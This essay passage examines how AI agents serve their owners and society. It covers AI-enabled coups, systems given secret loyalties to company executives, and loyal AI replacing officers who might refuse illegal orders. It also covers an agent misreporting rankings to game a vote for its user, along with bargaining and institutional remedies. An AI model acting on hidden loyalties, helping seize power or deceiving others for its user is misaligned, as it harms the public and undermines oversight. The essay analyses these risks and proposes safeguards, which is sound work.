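The traveller's agent can do only limited damage by booking airline seats. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens when loyal AI systems work for someone powerful. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others, including the army, then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks such as weapons development, strategy or persuasion.

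A rough calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If 100 copies of one model fill the same posts, whether they all comply depends on a single disposition. Real officers don't decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on earlier research on coups to argue that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether armed units comply. The number of refusals may therefore range from none, if the ruler seems certain to win, to many, if the ruler's hold on power looks weak.

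*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives weight to the ability of human staff to abandon or overthrow a leader. It notes that the danger can come from foreign enemies, from people at the companies that build military AI, or from leaders already in power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers it probably more plausible that existing leaders would gradually consolidate power than that a coup would occur, because no group of AIs has to conspire. AI would strengthen the leader's state but also make the leader dependent on the agents and the companies that supply them. This dependence could restrain the leader or hand control to a supplier.

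*AI Integrity* (2026) warns that when AI abilities jump suddenly, executives at leading AI companies may also face unprecedented temptation to give their systems secret loyalties. Even without secrecy, it may be hard to say when a company's rules for its AI become loyalty to the company's boss. The paper compares this to the blurred line in human organisations between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty".

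In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern hopes AI twins will be used in exactly these settings. He suggests that politicians' twins could hold an emergency debate at 4 a.m. while the politicians sleep, and that officers' twins could supervise drones that are too fast for people. He fears that urging armies to keep humans in the loop will lead to tired officers approving everything.

Whether this makes a coup easier depends on whose twins they are. If every drone answers to a copy of the president, nobody is left to refuse. If each officer has a faithful twin, the twins of officers who would have refused will refuse too, which is an advantage over an army of identical machines. But many officers probably don't know what they would do if ordered to fire on a crowd, and an archive of their emails rarely shows it. Imitation is also least reliable in situations the model has never seen.

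### The case for an agent that takes sides

An agent that isn't loyal to its user may be loyal to somebody else. Gwern argues that today's chatbots serve their owners, who profit from subscriptions and advertisements. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a human agent owes the client a legal duty of loyalty, and that a company could breach this duty by giving an AI agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. If the traveller's agent recommends a hotel in Denver because the hotel pays commission, the obvious remedy is to make the agent more loyal to her.

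Gwern's principle of "mental sovereignty" goes further and forbids any guidance that doesn't derive from the user. A guardian angel must also be able to say what the user would say, including things that are rude, weird or heretical. Gwern adds that the user's ethics are not the developer's problem. He accepts that company constitutions and terms of service may be appropriate in some cases, particularly for widely deployed superintelligent systems, but not for a user's private guardian angel.

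The history of morals is a good argument for letting each AI take on its own user's goals. If a company in 1800 had given every household an assistant with the respectable opinions of the day, many of those assistants would have declined to help with a pamphlet against slavery. Giving a billion users' assistants the same morality also gives great power to the few people who write it, and spreads their mistakes everywhere at once. Agents with different values at least make different mistakes, though their mistakes will differ less if they all start from the same underlying model.

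The principle is most convincing for what happens between a person and her own AI. The traveller should be able to draft an outrageous essay or explore a religion without a company steering her. The principle is much less convincing for what the AI does to others, such as a tenant the twin rejects or a crowd facing an officer's drones, because they aren't part of that private exchange. Gwern doesn't clearly separate these two kinds of case, and I expect most of the disagreement about his proposal to come from cases that are partly both, such as a twin that writes persuasive letters to thousands of voters.

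Gwern also has to protect users from the company that makes the twins. He proposes tamper-proof servers that users can check remotely, and special shares that keep control with the founders. The servers would stop the company from handing over the traveller's secrets, but they would also make it harder for anyone else to find out what her twin is doing to other people. The shares would limit the influence of investors' interests, but users would then depend on the good intentions of a few founders. That is uncomfortable because *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power.

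### Shared limits

The simplest remedy is to let each agent pursue its owner's values within limits that apply to every agent. The traveller's agent could favour her as long as it doesn't steal, deceive or hold seats it doesn't intend to use. In the flight example, the rule against holding unneeded seats gives each traveller 3 points instead of 1. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends limits of this kind for powerful users, such as requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends auditing the systems for secret loyalties.

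People who disagree about how to live can often agree on what nobody may do, so limits need less consensus than a complete shared morality. One weakness of limits is that somebody has to keep finding and closing loopholes, since Robbie was already within the rules when he cut in line. Another is that a limit on each agent may not be enough to restrain a million of them. Holding one spare seat may be harmless when one traveller's agent does it, but not when every traveller's agent does.

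### Adding up everyone's wishes

A more ambitious remedy is to have AI serve everyone's preferences together. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* summarises Russell's first guideline as requiring that a machine's only objective be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. This requires a way to combine different people's preferences, and simple methods fail quickly. Suppose the traveller, her sister and their father are choosing where to spend Christmas.

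| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Los Angeles | Washington | Melbourne |
| Sister | Washington | Melbourne | Los Angeles |
| Father | Melbourne | Los Angeles | Washington |

Two of the three prefer Los Angeles to Washington, two prefer Washington to Melbourne, and two prefer Melbourne to Los Angeles, so majority voting produces a cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and it doesn't simply follow one person. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks a winner from three or more possible outcomes and isn't a dictatorship, someone can sometimes do better by misreporting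 her ranking. An agent loyal to her would find those occasions and misreport for her.

These theorems concern rankings, but an AI that knows each person well could also report how much each option matters to her. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and the group follow the standard axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying all the traveller's scores by ten changes none of her choices, so her behaviour can't show whether she cares about Christmas ten times as much as her sister does. Brain data doesn't obviously help, because a decoder has to be calibrated to each person.

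Russell lists further problems, including the preferences of evil people and the wish to be better off than one's neighbours. If a machine simply adds up everyone's preferences, a thousand spectators who each gain 1 point from someone's humiliation outweigh a victim who loses 500. Most people would want to exclude the spectators' pleasure, but then the machine would be doing more than adding up preferences.

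### Bargaining between agents

Agents could instead keep their owners' separate values and negotiate. If the two flight agents can make a binding promise, they will both agree to book one seat. A standard proposal for choosing among possible deals, due to John Nash, is to maximise the product of the gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what the two people get from the deal and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get without one. This avoids Harsanyi's problem with weights, since multiplying one person's scores by ten doesn't change which deal wins.

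Bargaining also favours people who would do better without a deal. If two people are dividing $100, value money equally and get nothing without a deal, each receives $50. If one of them would get $40 without a deal, that person receives $70 and the other $30. People without an agent are not represented, and two agents may agree on something that suits both their owners but harms a neighbour.

Secrecy can also prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Suppose the car's seller would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay $12,500. The agents that Li and Shi would score as loyal conceal those figures, and the sale may fail because each holds out too long for a better price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile sale when both sides' valuations are private. Agents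 that could prove their owners' true limits to each other might miss fewer of these sales, but they would have to reveal what loyalty was supposed to keep confidential.

### Changing the institutions as well

Edelman and colleagues claim that aligning each AI with its operator can't guarantee a good result for society, so they want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. The flight example shows how an institution can help. If the airline charges a fee worth 2 points for holding spare seats, hoarding earns 2 instead of 4 when the other agent books one seat, and −1 instead of 1 when both hoard. Booking one seat is then better in both cases, without any change to the agents' values.

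Many institutions lack information about what they ought to protect. In Edelman and colleagues' example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market. They propose "thick models of value", which record what people care about, and why, in a more structured way so that less is lost at each step. If someone asks for help with her health, an assistant using such a model might establish that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues hope agents with this kind of information could also find deals that benefit both sides.

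This remedy goes further than a list of prohibitions because it tries to change what companies and markets reward. It is also the least developed, and Edelman and colleagues describe the work as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They say that thick models need not impose one vision of the good life, but somebody still has to decide which of the traveller's wishes are values and which are addictions or fads. They also note that democratic regulation takes years or decades to respond. The airline could introduce its fee in an afternoon, but it would set the fee in its own interest.
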